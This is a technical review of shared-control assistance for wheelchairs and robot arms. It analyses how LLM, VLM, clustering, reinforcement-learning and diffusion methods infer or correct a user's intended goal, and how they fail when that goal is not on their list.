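Fu and colleagues recognised that the user's goal might still be missing and added a simple form of misfit detection. If the user's input points more than 90 degrees away from the motion for every candidate goal, the arm gives no help. The LLM also takes the mismatch into account when it next proposes goals.

This rule works in the earlier example where all three listed places were behind the user and the belief in the doorway still rose to 0.97. It doesn't work for the window, because a push that misses the doorway by 30 degrees passes easily. A push in any direction would pass in that example, because the doorway, the desk and the charging point are spread so widely around the chair. If each goal's motion is a straight line to it, a push can fail only when all the goals lie on one side of the chair. Adding goals to the list therefore weakens the test,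 and the LLM would get no sign that anything was missing.

The cap of 0.95 on the belief in any one goal limits the runaway confidence that Aronson and Short described. Without the cap, a user who pushed ten times straight at the doorway and then changed their mind would need 11 pushes at the desk to make it the most likely goal, compared with two with the cap. The cap doesn't prevent help towards the wrong goal, as the window example showed earlier, because help starts at a belief of 0.8.

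The small assistance share of 0.1 is the user's main protection. It keeps the drift towards the doorway to about 3 degrees, as calculated earlier, or about 5 degrees for someone who can push the joystick only halfway. Even a user who can manage only a ninth of a full push could hold the chair still against the machine's command. But if the user stopped at the window and let go, the formula would make the chair creep towards the doorway at a tenth of the machine's commanded speed, unless the designer added a rule to stop it.

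New proposals help once they put the window on the list. Suppose a new round gives the doorway nine proposals, the desk six, the charging point three and the window two, and β is still 2. As the user pushes towards the window, the belief in the doorway peaks at about 0.65, which is too low for the chair to start helping. After six pushes the window is the likeliest goal, and after 11 the belief in it passes 0.8 and the chair begins to help the user get there. So even a starting belief of 0.1 in the right goal is enough to prevent help towards the wrong one.

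### Asking before helping

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also generates the list of goals from the scene, but its robot asks for permission before it helps. The robot has two arms and a wheeled base, so its goals include places to drive to as well as objects to handle.

CASPER uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text. The VLM first lists things the user could do, each a combination of a skill and a target, such as driving to a desk. It then uses recent camera images and the robot's movements to pick the most likely item on the list. The software runs this second step several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. The robot announces the suggestion, and the user accepts or rejects it with a key. If the user accepts, the robot carries out the suggested action by itself and then returns control.

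Thirteen able-bodied people tried CASPER on three tasks with several steps, such as fetching a jar of pasta, driving to a table and pouring the pasta into a container. With CASPER, they succeeded 89 percent of the time and took 219 seconds on average, compared with 76 percent and 256 seconds without assistance. With two older predictors, one based on nearness and the other on Bayes' rule, success was only 40 and 45 percent. In a separate test on recorded steering, the VLM chose the pan as the place to pour the pasta, while the older predictors sometimes chose a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved towards it.

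In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the user was driving to an area of wooden floor. Like a patch of sun, an area of floor isn't an object in the usual sense, and a doorway detector wouldn't find it. The example suggests that a VLM could add some places like this to the list of candidate goals.

Yet once the list exists, the closed-world assumption returns. The VLM's prompt includes the line "You should only choose from the list of task choices provided!" Agreement between repeated answers shows how consistently the VLM picks the same item, but it isn't evidence that the right item is on the list. If the user wants to go to the window and the list omits it, the VLM may choose the doorway every time.

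A wheelchair that worked this way would protect users by letting them refuse a suggestion. It would not turn towards the doorway until the user agreed, whatever the software had predicted. Answering yes or no also suits people who drive with a switch or a sip-and-puff tube. However, someone going to an unlisted place may have to reject one suggestion after another.

### Blending without a list

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not predict the user's goal, and keeps no list of goals or belief about which one the user wants. It blends joystick input with the output of a vision-language-action model, which produces a robot's movements directly from camera images and a written instruction. The model still needs that instruction, and it may carry out the wrong task. It has full control when the user leaves the joystick alone.

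Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for sharing control while the user is steering. Equal blending sets the assistance share at 0.5. Takeover gives the user full control. The agreement rule raises the share as the two commands line up:

assistance share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−6 × cosine of the angle between the commands))

They tested the rules with 14 people in simulation, 13 of whom also used a real robot arm. The table shows their results alongside a calculation for a hypothetical wheelchair whose model steers toward the doorway while the user steers toward the window.

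| Rule | Success in simulation (measured) | Success with a real arm (measured) | Assistance share at the window (calculated) | Drift from the user's course (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 44% | 35% | 0 | 0° |
| Equal blending | 44% | 64% | 0.5 | 15° |
| Takeover | 66% | 77% | 0 | 0° |
| Agreement | 75% | 67% | 0.99 | 30° |

The model alone succeeded only 8 percent of the time in both settings, much less often than people and the model together. With assistance, people steered less than half the time. A person with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) also tried the system at home, and did at least as well with assistance as without it while finishing sooner.

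The agreement rule did best in simulation, but it would be the worst of the three for a user heading to the window. It treats a 30-degree difference as near-complete agreement, so it gives the machine almost all the control. The user would have to push at right angles to the doorway's direction to get back even half of it. Takeover would let the user reach the window without being pulled toward the doorway, as long as they kept pushing. If they let go on arrival, the model would drive them to the doorway.

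In simulation, people succeeded no more often with equal blending than with unassisted control, and they didn't find it less work. Zhou and colleagues thought the workload probably stayed high because one task required people to keep moving directly against the model's movement, and when both commands have equal weight and length, opposite directions cancel out.

### Twelve people and three scenes

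Fu and colleagues compared their method with CASPER, SAPS and unassisted control. Twelve people, average age 22, sat beside a table and used a joystick to operate a robot arm. Half had experience with robots. Each of the three scenes contained several objects and tasks, and a task counted as successful if the person finished it within 90 seconds.

Before testing two of the scenes, the researchers gave CASPER and their own method the same library of skills (short programs for actions such as opening a cabinet) and trained SAPS on ten extra demonstrations of each task. Users also told SAPS their goal aloud, whereas the new method had to infer it. In these scenes, the new method had a higher success rate and a shorter total time than CASPER or SAPS. It also predicted the goal more accurately than CASPER, which was often wrong and had to be overridden.

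Nobody prepared any skills for the third scene. On the first run with the new method, the user did all the steering while the software recorded the movements. The LLM used the recording to write a skill for that task, and later corrections by the user improved it. By the third run, every attempt succeeded, compared with about 67 percent for SAPS.

That comparison favours the new method, because people repeated the scene three times with it and so had extra practice. Success rates and total times were also similar with the new method and with unassisted control, but people spent less time steering with the new method. For a wheelchair user who tires easily, steering less could matter more than arriving sooner.

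Eleven of the 12 users preferred the new method, and the other preferred unassisted control. Eight ranked SAPS last. Users complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal" and that SAPS resisted their inputs. However, Fu and colleagues ran CASPER with a different model from the one its designers used, so its poor guesses may not reflect the original system.

The study also used printed markers to identify objects so that detection errors wouldn't affect the comparison, although the researchers showed in a video that the method can work without markers. Every task involved an object that the software could name, so the study didn't test what happens when someone wants to go to an empty spot.

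### Wheelchairs that take spoken destinations

Wheelchair researchers have mostly used language more simply, by letting the user state the destination. The chair then doesn't have to infer the destination from the joystick, so the user's steering can't lead it to assign a high probability to the wrong one.

*Smart Wheelchair with Semi- and Fully Autonomous Navigation* (Mandel, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the most thorough test of such a chair from 2025 or 2026. The user says the name of a destination shown on a screen, confirms it on a keypad and holds the joystick to one side while the chair drives, and letting go interrupts the trip. Sixteen people in Italy drove it between a conference room, a break room with a coffee machine, and a lobby, while 36 others walked or stood nearby.

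The chair scored an average of 4.7 out of 5 on whether it always arrived at its destination, though some people found it too slow. Many of the drivers were probably not regular wheelchair users, since the group's familiarity with wheelchairs averaged 2.7 on a five-point scale.

All the destinations were named points on a map prepared in advance. A user who wanted to go to the window would have to switch to the joystick and steer there, with help only to avoid collisions. That is still much better than being pulled through the doorway.

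Other recent chairs also rely on places known beforehand. The chair in *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM* (Benayed and Masmoudi, 2026) responds to a small set of commands, such as "go to the kitchen", and reached its goal in 94 percent of tests. Benayed and Masmoudi trained its speech recognition partly on speech from people with mild speech impairments. The chair in *Design and Implementation of an Interactive System for Service Robot Control* has a chatbot but keeps the user's frequent destinations in a database. In *SAATT Nav* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2026), an LLM controls a simulated wheelchair's local steering. It predicts what pedestrians will do and receives the user's intent as an input.

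*Autonomous Wheelchairs Deployment in Healthcare Facilities* (Guo and Shi, 2026) describes the same limit in commercial products. WHILL's chairs at airports and the DROVE module for homes travel between predefined destinations and can't act on a request such as "go to the orange chair next to the door". Guo and Shi are building a prototype, SWee, meant to accept goals described in ordinary language, but they have not yet completed a clinical deployment.

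### Places without names and reasons nobody can see

A request like the one for the orange chair could describe many unlisted destinations, because the user can locate a place by the things around it. Goal prediction from the joystick is more restricted because both CASPER and the particle filter represent a goal as an action and an object. "By the window" may be on the list, but "halfway between the sofa and the radiator, out of the draught" is not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't support finer intentions, such as a precise path.

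Even when the goal is a named object, the chair may stop in the wrong spot. When the particle filter has no skill for a goal, it assumes a straight line to the object. A person who wants to look out of the window may prefer to sit a metre back from it, at an angle, with the sun behind them.

The user's reasons are even harder to supply. An LLM can propose sitting at a desk because people often do that in a room with a desk. It cannot infer from a list of furniture that this user is avoiding a noisy relative, waiting for a visitor or returning to where a friend used to sit. A record of past trips could help with places the user visits often, but not with a first visit.

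Speech avoids this problem because the user can name a place without giving a reason. But the software must be able to recognise the user's speech, and the user must be willing to let everyone in the room hear the destination.

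## Learning driving patterns instead of listing destinations

A wheelchair user heading to a window goes forward, turns and steers past furniture, much as they would when heading to a doorway. Software that predicts only these movements doesn't need a destination. In *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference*, Zolotas and Demiris (2021) tried to learn such movements from recorded wheelchair driving without giving the software any destinations.

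The paper that introduced DiSCVAE (Disentangled Sequence Clustering Variational Autoencoder) treats an intention as a goal plus a plan for getting there. It argues that most methods need a list of labelled goals in advance, which is often unrealistic outside a narrow task. DiSCVAE is a neural network that instead sorts short stretches of driving into groups, or clusters.

Eight healthy people aged 25 to 33, all with experience of a robotic wheelchair, drove one by joystick around three mapped areas. They followed a random route shown by arrows on a screen. Ten times a second, the chair recorded the joystick command and the distances its laser sensors measured all around it. Zolotas and Demiris cut the recordings into 8,883 two-second sequences and kept those from the third area for testing. They did not give the network the arrows or a map.

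In an earlier version of the paper, one driver accounts for 5,802 of the sequences, about two thirds of the total. The patterns may therefore reflect that person's style more than you would expect from the number of drivers.

### How the network groups driving

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, which training changes gradually to improve a score. In an autoencoder, one part of the network, called the encoder, compresses the data into a short code, and another part, called the decoder, approximately rebuilds the data from that code. Because the code is short, the network can score well only if the code keeps the most important features of the data.

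DiSCVAE handles each two-second sequence in five steps:

1. The encoder combines the joystick and laser readings at each of the 20 time steps, then runs through them forwards and backwards to summarise the whole sequence.
2. From the summary, it estimates the probability that the sequence belongs to each cluster.
3. It produces a global code of 16 numbers for what stays constant, such as the fact that the chair is turning left in a tight space.
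4. It produces a local code of 16 numbers for every time step, for what changes, such as the chair's speed.
5. The decoder uses the global and local codes to rebuild the joystick commands and laser readings.

The split between constant and changing features comes from this structure. A single global code covers the full two seconds, so it is poorly suited to storing anything that changes. The local codes must also be small, because otherwise they can hold everything and leave the global code with nothing useful. When Zolotas and Demiris enlarged the local code from 16 numbers to 32 and then 64, the accuracy of identifying manoeuvres from the global code fell from 78 percent to 54 and then 23.

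The codes are ranges of likely values instead of exact numbers, which is what "variational" refers to. Each cluster has its own typical range of global codes. In simplified form, the score that training tries to raise is:

score = accuracy of the rebuilt sequence − departure of the codes from their expected ranges − departure of the cluster probabilities from equality

The second term encourages similar sequences to have similar codes. The third discourages a confident choice of cluster unless that choice improves the rest of the score. Zolotas and Demiris included it partly to stop the clusters from merging into one.

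The network can also run in reverse to generate possible continuations of a drive. The software picks a cluster, draws a global code from that cluster's range and keeps the code fixed. At each time step it draws a local code based on the movement so far, and the decoder turns the two codes into the next joystick command and laser readings. The commands trace a path. Another draw from the same cluster gives a somewhat different path, while a different cluster might give a turn instead of a straight line.

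The paper illustrates this with one moment from a real drive. To keep the picture readable, it uses a version of the network with six clusters instead of the 13 in the version that Zolotas and Demiris tested. The most probable cluster led towards the arrow that the driver was following.

### How well the clusters matched the manoeuvres

Zolotas and Demiris checked the clusters against labels they generated automatically. They first classed each sequence as narrow or wide according to how close the obstacles were. Each laser reading scored 0 if the obstacle was at least 1.3 metres away, 1 if it was within half a metre, and a proportionate value in between. If the average score was above a threshold, the sequence was narrow. They then used the chair's measured motion to assign one of six manoeuvres: forward, reverse, a forward turn to either side, or a turn on the spot to either side. Combining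 the two widths with the six manoeuvres gave 12 labels.

Some clusters had a clear meaning. One contained most of the reversing in narrow spaces, two corresponded to turning left and right on the spot, and two others mainly to driving forward in the open. But overall, the clusters matched the labels only weakly. On a scale from 0, where the cluster gives no information about the label, to 1, where each determines the other, the score was 0.264 with 13 clusters and 0.133 with six. In the earlier version of the paper, the clusters alone gave the right label on the new map 33 percent of the time.

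The paper's main result, 82.3 percent, comes from adding a simple classifier that compares a sequence's global code with those of labelled sequences and picks the label of the most similar ones. The table compares this method with five others on the third map.

| Method | Correct labels | Error in predicted joystick commands |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, trained on the labels | 12.3% | not measured |
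| Support vector machine, trained on the labels | 48.3% | not measured |
| Neural network trained on the labels (BiLSTM) | 56.3% | not measured |
| Autoencoder with no global code or clusters (VRNN) | 65.1% | 0.15 |
| Autoencoder with a global code but no clusters (DSeqVAE) | 73.2% | 0.26 |
| DiSCVAE | 82.3% | 0.14 |

The last three methods used the same kind of classifier, so the comparison suggests that the global code and the clusters each helped. The new map was a demanding test because its most common manoeuvre was narrow reversing, whereas on the other two maps it was turning on the spot in the open.

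But the labels describe what the chair did during those two seconds, so a correct label means that the software recognised a movement, not that it predicted one. The joystick error is a more direct measure of prediction because it covers the next second, and there DiSCVAE was barely better than the VRNN. Although the network learned without labels, Zolotas and Demiris used them to choose the size of the codes and the number of clusters.

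### How often a controller would have interfered

Zolotas and Demiris then used the recordings to calculate how often a shared controller would have intervened if it had been switched on. Because the drivers were skilled and never hit anything, Zolotas and Demiris counted every intervention as a mistake.

Zolotas and Demiris took the controller from their earlier study of augmented reality on a robotic wheelchair, *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality* (2020). *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, by Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, describes an earlier controller from the same laboratory. It projects the chair's path from the joystick command and leaves the command unchanged if the path is clear. If the chair would hit something, it chooses another command that balances clearance against closeness to the driver's direction and speed.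 A controller like this intervenes to steer the chair away from an obstacle, not towards a destination.

How often the controller intervenes depends on how it predicts the chair's path. The simplest method assumes that the chair will keep its present speed and rate of turn. Suppose someone turns into a doorway at 45 degrees per second and plans to straighten out after one second. A two-second projection at that rate has the chair turn 90 degrees, perhaps into the door frame, so the controller intervenes unnecessarily. A network trained on real driving could predict that the driver will straighten out.

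On all three maps, both DiSCVAE and the VRNN would have caused significantly fewer interventions than the constant-speed method (p ≤ 0.01). In the earlier version of the paper, the controller would have intervened for an average of 24.5 percent of a trial with the constant-speed method, 19.8 percent with the VRNN and 12.9 percent with DiSCVAE, across six drivers. In the final version, DiSCVAE's advantage over the VRNN is significant only on the first map, which was one of the training maps. The test is therefore much stronger evidence for learned prediction than for clusters, because the VRNN has no clusters.

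The assistance was off throughout the test, so the drivers never felt the chair change their commands and had no reason to adjust their steering the way people in Aronson and Short's experiments did. The test also counted only unnecessary interventions, so a predictor that always forecast a clear path would have scored perfectly without preventing any collisions.

The network learned from people who don't hit walls, so if a user with poor control drifts towards one, it might predict the timely correction that a skilled driver would make. The controller would then step in too late. To measure that risk, researchers would need recordings of people who sometimes need help.

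### A list of movements instead of places

The main benefit for the person going to the window is that the software can't mistake a doorway for their destination, because it doesn't choose from a list of destinations. Driving straight across an open room is the same pattern wherever the person is going. DiSCVAE also analyses each two-second sequence separately, so its confidence can't build up over a whole trip as the belief in the doorway did.

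Its thirteen clusters are still a closed list, though. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) criticised methods that reduce people's intentions to a few goals or a limited number of strategies, because they ignore any intention outside the model. The same criticism applies to the clusters, because their probabilities add up to one. If a user rocks the chair back and forth to free a wheel from the edge of a carpet, the network has to put the movement in some cluster, even if nobody did that in the recordings.

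A wrong cluster should usually do less harm than a wrong destination, because it affects only the next second or two before the software makes a new estimate from new driving. Each cluster also covers a range of movements, rather than one fixed place like a doorway on a map. But for someone with a tremor, the same error could recur every few seconds. All eight drivers were healthy, so the study can't show how often that would happen.

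The network could detect misfits itself. If the decoder rebuilds a sequence badly, the movement is probably unlike those in the training data, and the chair could leave the user in control. Zolotas and Demiris didn't test this, and like other misfit detectors, it might fail for people with unsteady steering.

The six manoeuvres also don't include standing still, which the user does on reaching the window. The clusters may have captured it anyway, but one couldn't tell from the labels.

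The short horizon also limits how the chair can help. At 1 metre per second, two seconds of driving covers 2 metres, half the distance to the window in the earlier example. Predictions this short can be useful in live control, but the chair can't use them to work out which way to go round a table or how to line up with a desk on the far side of the room. A chair with the desk on its list of destinations could help with both.

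### Tests with the assistance on

No published trial seems to have used DiSCVAE's clusters to steer a chair with someone in it. Zolotas's doctoral thesis, *Explainable shared control in assistive robotics*, reports two user studies on the robotic wheelchair, but these tested augmented-reality displays that showed users what the controller was doing. The clustering part of the thesis again used recorded driving.

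In Sydney, Valls Miró, who had worked on the chair with six learned destinations, helped develop a predictor that uses neither destinations nor clusters. In *Intention Modelling with Normalizing Flows for User-centric Collaborative Navigation*, Katuwandeniya, Kiss and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict a wheelchair's path over the next four seconds from its last four seconds of movement, a camera image and the current joystick command. The network generates many possible paths and calculates how probable each one is.

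The data came from about an hour of driving a simulated wheelchair through city streets. Without the joystick command, the most likely predicted path ended an average of 1.80 metres from where the chair actually went, and adding the command reduced the error to 1.51 metres. That may be good enough on a pavement, but it is wider than most doorways. The researchers tested prediction on recorded driving, which they presented as a step towards shared control.

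Zhang and colleagues tested short-range prediction with the assistance on, in a study where ten people steered a real mobile robot. The robot had a map and the position of its final goal. The operator also had to guide it to unlisted destinations along the way, which they could identify only as they went, for example from the robot's camera.

The robot follows a planned path until the operator steers. A controller then keeps the operator's commands safe, while the software redraws the path. It assumes that the operator will keep going in roughly the direction of their recent steering, within a cone that starts at the robot. If the cone is h metres long and extends r metres to each side at its far end, the furthest the operator is expected to turn from that direction is:

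greatest angle = arctan(r ÷ h)

With h at 3 metres and r at 1 metre, the cone extends 18 degrees to each side of its centre line. If the user steers straight at the window, a doorway 30 degrees to the left would be outside the cone. The software plans the next stretch of the path inside the cone, then the rest from there to the final goal. A neural network determines when to redraw the path and how long and wide the cone should be.

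Zhang and colleagues reported less work for the operators and greater safety than with existing forms of assistance, with no loss of efficiency. This is better evidence than a calculation on recordings, because the operators could react to what the robot did. However, the network was trained entirely on simulated drivers, and *Robot Trajectron V2* points out that such methods still rely on assumptions about how users behave. For example, a driver who often changes direction abruptly would not fit the cone.

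The robot in this study also had a known final goal, which a wheelchair without a list of destinations wouldn't have. When the operator let go, the robot continued to that goal along its new path. A wheelchair that did the same would take its user away from the window.

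## Learning to assist from rewards and examples, without a list

A network that predicts the user's next movement can't evaluate whether that movement is good. The assistant in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) learns to do this by trial and reward. It is model-free, meaning that it needs no explicit model of how the machine moves, how the user steers or where the user might want to go.

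In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions lead to more reward. Here the reward has two parts. The designer writes one part, such as a penalty for crashing, which applies wherever the user is going. The user provides the other part, for example by pressing a button at the end of a trip to show whether it succeeded. The user can reward any outcome, so nobody has to list the possible destinations in advance.

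A neural network receives the state of the machine and its surroundings, and the user's current input. For each possible action it estimates a value, the total reward expected after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. The user's input improves the estimate because it hints at what the user wants. The network receives only the current input, so its confidence can't grow over a series of pushes, as the belief in the doorway did.

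### The closest action that is good enough

If the machine always took the most valuable action, it would often ignore the user, who then couldn't learn from the effects of their own steering. Reddy and colleagues' software therefore rules out the poor actions and picks, from the rest, the one closest to the user's command. An action passes if:

value of the action − lowest value ≥ (1 − tolerance) × (highest value − lowest value)

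The tolerance runs from 0 to 1. At 0, only the best action passes. At 1, every action passes, so the user's command goes through unchanged. (Reddy and colleagues write the tolerance as α, but it isn't the assistance share.)

The table applies the rule to a wheelchair with four possible actions, using invented values. In this example, everyone in training went to the doorway or the desk, and the user is now pushing straight ahead towards the window.

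| Action | Value | Value above the lowest | Passes at tolerance 0.2 (needs 8) | Passes at tolerance 0.6 (needs 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left, towards the doorway | 8 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Straight ahead, towards the window | 5 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Turn right, towards the desk | 3 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Stop | −2 | 0 | No | No |

At a tolerance of 0.6, the chair goes straight on, as the user asked. At 0.2, it turns left, because no other action passes.

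The user may still have trouble stopping at the window. The chair rejects the action with the lowest value at every tolerance below 1, because that action's value above the lowest is zero. A network trained only on trips to the doorway and the desk might well give stopping at the window the lowest value, since no trip earned a reward there, and the chair would then not stop when the user told it to.

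The rule also compares the actions only with one another. As Reddy and colleagues point out, multiplying all the values by the same positive number doesn't change which actions pass. If the values in the table were a thousand times smaller, the network would be assigning the actions almost equal values, yet at a tolerance of 0.2 the chair would still turn left. The division in Bayes' rule similarly hides a poor fit.

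### A landing game and a drone

Reddy and colleagues tested their assistant on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags are in a different place each time. The player can see them, but the assistant doesn't receive their position.

The study compared three versions of the assistant. The first was given the possible landing sites and a model of how the player steers, and inferred the intended site with Bayes' rule. The second was given the possible sites and learned to predict the right one from recorded play. The third was given neither the sites nor the player's habits and worked from the raw input. The versions with the list of sites did better with a simulated player whose only fault was slow reactions, so a list is useful when the goal is on it, although the benefit depended on the tolerance.

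The version without a list reduced crashes more than it increased successful landings. For the slow-reacting player, crashes fell from 75 to 19 percent, and successes rose from 15 to 29 percent.

Twelve people then played 20 practice games, followed by 30 games with assistance and 30 without. The tolerance was 0.6. With assistance, every participant succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. People and software together succeeded more often than the software alone, but also crashed more often. Participants said the assistance helped them avoid crashes but was somewhat inconsistent, and that it steadied the craft so aggressively that it slowed the descent.

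The other study used a real drone. Four people each made 20 flights with assistance and 20 without. They had 30 seconds to land on a pad with the drone's camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair or a door. Assistance significantly increased successes and reduced crashes, though Reddy and colleagues called the evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few participants.

In this study the software received the destination, which was the position of the landing pad, and earned more reward the closer the drone came to it. Only the direction of the camera was hidden from it. The researchers set the tolerance to 1 while the user was pressing keys and to 0 when the user let go, so the software never altered a command. Users tended to turn the drone towards the object and then let the software fly to the pad.

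The drone study therefore shows that a person and a learned controller can divide a task well, but not that the controller can help with an unknown destination. A wheelchair controller built the same way, with the doorway as its goal, would drive to the doorway once the user let go of the joystick, as SAPS would under its takeover rule.

### Making an input more like an expert's

A reward that produces the right behaviour can be hard to design. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained their assistant on recordings of expert control instead of rewards. They removed the goals from the recordings, so the network learned what experts do in each situation but not where they were going.

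The network is a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from data. Image generators use the same technique. The assistant first adds noise to the user's input:

noisy input = √a × user's input + √(1 − a) × random noise

The number a starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the software adds more noise. The network then removes the noise in steps, based on the machine's current state, and the result resembles what an expert did in that state. The forward diffusion ratio sets how much noise the software adds. When the ratio is 0, the user's input passes through unchanged, and when it is 1, the noise wipes out the input and the network produces an expert action unrelated to what the user asked for.

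In between, people did better with the assistance. Seventeen people played Lunar Lander and a variant in which they had to reach a point above the ground. Their success rate rose from 2 to 32 percent in the original game and from 17 to 35 percent in the variant. Another 14 people used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts. With assistance, they succeeded every time, compared with 89 percent without it, and needed about a third fewer steps.

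But the method can only make an input resemble something in the recordings. Suppose the user pushes straight at the window, but from the wheelchair's position experts drove only to the doorway, 30 degrees to the left of the window, or to the desk, 60 degrees to the right, equally often. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 15 degrees and the network removes it perfectly, the output points to the doorway about five times in six and to the desk the rest of the time, never to the window. On average, the chair heads about 15 degrees to the left of the user's course.

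This is a simplified case, and with little noise the real method changes the input only slightly. Still, Yoneda and colleagues write that the outcomes a user wants "need to exist in the demonstrations".

Two of their simulations show what happens when the recordings outweigh the user. In one, the recordings led to two corners of an open space, and the simulated user always wanted the left one. Without assistance, the user reached it in two of ten attempts. Most attempts succeeded with a moderate ratio, but with a ratio close to 1 they split evenly between the two corners.

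In the other simulation, a robot arm pushed a block towards one of two zones. One simulated user gave no input, and without assistance the block never reached a zone. At a ratio of only 0.2, it ended up in a zone in 93 percent of runs. This would be a serious fault in a wheelchair, where no input usually means the user wants to stay put.

### Stepping in only when every goal would benefit

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added a safeguard called interventional diffusion assistance. The diffusion model still proposes an action, but the software uses it only if it has a higher value than the user's own action for every possible goal. Otherwise the user's command goes through unchanged. The software compares the actions using values learned by a reinforcement-learning expert that had access to the goals.

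This method still needs a set of possible goals, but an incomplete set does less harm than in the belief calculation. If the user pushes towards the window and the diffusion model proposes turning towards the doorway, the turn is better for the doorway but worse for the desk, so the software follows the user's command. A larger set makes the software intervene less often, because the proposal has to be better for more goals.

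The protection is weaker once the user reaches the destination. In the earlier floor plan, the window lies outside the region bounded by the listed goals, so all of them are on one side of it. If an action's value depends only on how much closer it brings the chair to a goal, then for every listed goal, backing away from the window has a higher value than stopping there. If the diffusion model proposed backing away, the rule would let it override the user's command to stop.

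McMahan and colleagues proved that the safeguard doesn't make a near-perfect user do worse. The proof assumes that the user's goal is in the set, so it doesn't cover someone who wants to sit by the window. They tested the method with simulated users on a two-jointed arm and Lunar Lander, and with people on Lunar Lander. People reported more autonomy with it than with constant assistance, and preferred it to constant assistance and to no assistance.

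They also argued that the method can generalise to goals it didn't encounter in training. The window example suggests that relying on this is fairly safe when the new goal lies between familiar ones, but not when it lies beyond them all.

### Faster and more selective correction

Later work has tried to make such assistance faster and better at preserving the user's intention. Yoneda and colleagues' full process has 50 steps, although their assistant runs only part of it. *FlashBack* (Sun et al., 2025) reduces the correction to a single run of the network, to keep up with real-time control, and was tested on simulated and real robots. *DiSCo* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) plans a sequence of actions consistent with the user's past ones, which together may reveal an intention that a single push doesn't. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) applies partial noising to driving a vehicle, using the amount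 of noise to pass control gradually from the driver to the software.

*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results. Its software corrects commands from other robot software rather than from a person. It uses a flow model, which learns to turn random noise smoothly into expert actions. On a real robot arm, correction raised successes at plugging in a charger from 18 of 40 attempts to 40 of 40, and at carrying a cup around an obstacle from 2 of 30 to 22 of 30.

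They also deliberately disturbed the commands of a good simulated controller and compared several ways of correcting them, including their own adaptations of the earlier methods.

| Success rate in simulation | No correction | Yoneda and colleagues | *FlashBack* | Best flow-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through a slalom | 40.6% | 24.8% | 49.6% | 59.2% |
| Placing a can | 44.2% | 49.5% | 58.8% | 66.8% |
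| Entering a code on a keypad | 48.5% | 63.1% | 62.4% | 72.4% |

The slalom is the task most like driving a wheelchair, and Yoneda and colleagues' method did worse on it than no correction. Sun and colleagues think that a short stretch of movement in the slalom reveals little about the chosen route, so noise easily erases what the controller intended. Trips to the window and the doorway may also look alike for most of the way.

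Some versions of the flow-based method first check whether a command needs correcting. The software scores how unusual the command is and counts how many expert commands in a reference set score at least as high:

p = (1 + number of expert commands at least as unusual) ÷ (1 + number of expert commands in the set)

It corrects the command if p is 0.005 or less. With 999 expert commands for comparison, that means at most four are as unusual as the new one. In the tests, the check flagged 0.3 percent of the undisturbed commands and 76 percent of the disturbed ones.

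This check works against a user heading to an unlisted destination, because it corrects unfamiliar commands. Jonnavittula and colleagues' SARI instead gave the user control when an input looked unfamiliar. Correction is reasonable when the commands come from robot software with a known task, since an unfamiliar command is then probably a mistake. A person who gives one may have slipped, or may want to go somewhere new.

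### Whether the training goals are a hidden list

These methods don't give the program a list of destinations, but their rewards and examples still come from trips to particular places. Fu and colleagues say that such assistance is usually limited by the actions in its training and may struggle with unseen tasks. Farhadi and colleagues say that software that learns to infer intentions from data struggles with new intentions. Both statements are general judgements rather than measurements.

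The best counterargument comes from Lunar Lander. The landing site could be anywhere along the ground, so training wasn't concentrated on a few places, and much of what the software learned was how to avoid crashing. If a wheelchair were trained on trips to every part of the floor, its training would include trips to the window.

But such broad training would also make the software less helpful. If experts had driven in every direction from a given spot, almost any push would resemble one of theirs, and the software would have little to correct except pushes towards a wall. Recordings concentrated on doorways and desks can teach the chair to line up with them, but that training can also pull a user towards a doorway or desk when the user wants something else.

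A hidden list is also harder to check than a written one. A therapist can read "doorway, desk, charging point" and notice that the window is missing, but can't spot the same gap by looking at a network trained on millions of actions.

Researchers could measure the pull directly by training one assistant with trips to the window and another without them, then asking people to drive to the window with each. Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Yoneda and colleagues ran a test like this, and their test goals came from the same range as their training goals. The closest evidence comes from a simulation, in which the block moved to a familiar zone when the user gave no input.

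### What the learning would take on a wheelchair

None of the studies by Reddy, Yoneda, McMahan and their colleagues involved a wheelchair. Only 18 people tried the assistance on a real machine, in the drone study and the disk-placing task. The rest of the evidence comes from games, simulated robots and simulated users.

Reddy and colleagues needed between 236 and 800 training games, depending on the simulated player. If each wheelchair trip took a minute, that many trips would take between 4 and 13 hours, and many of the early ones would go wrong. To spare people this, the researchers first trained the software without a person, then adjusted it to each participant. Doing the same for a wheelchair would require a simulator, and its designers would have to decide where the simulated trips end.

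Learning from examples avoids the failed trips but takes a lot of data. Yoneda and colleagues used 100,000 recorded steps for each goal in their two-corner test and 10 million for Lunar Lander, all generated by expert programs. Zolotas and Demiris's wheelchair recordings have ten joystick readings a second. At that rate, 100,000 steps would be nearly 3 hours of expert driving per destination, and 10 million would be about 280 hours.

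A trained assistant may also suit only one way of steering. One of Reddy and colleagues' simulated players only signalled which way to go. It succeeded 46 percent of the time with an assistant trained with it, but at most 10 percent of the time with assistants trained with other players or with none. A wheelchair user who changes from a joystick to head switches might therefore need a newly trained assistant.

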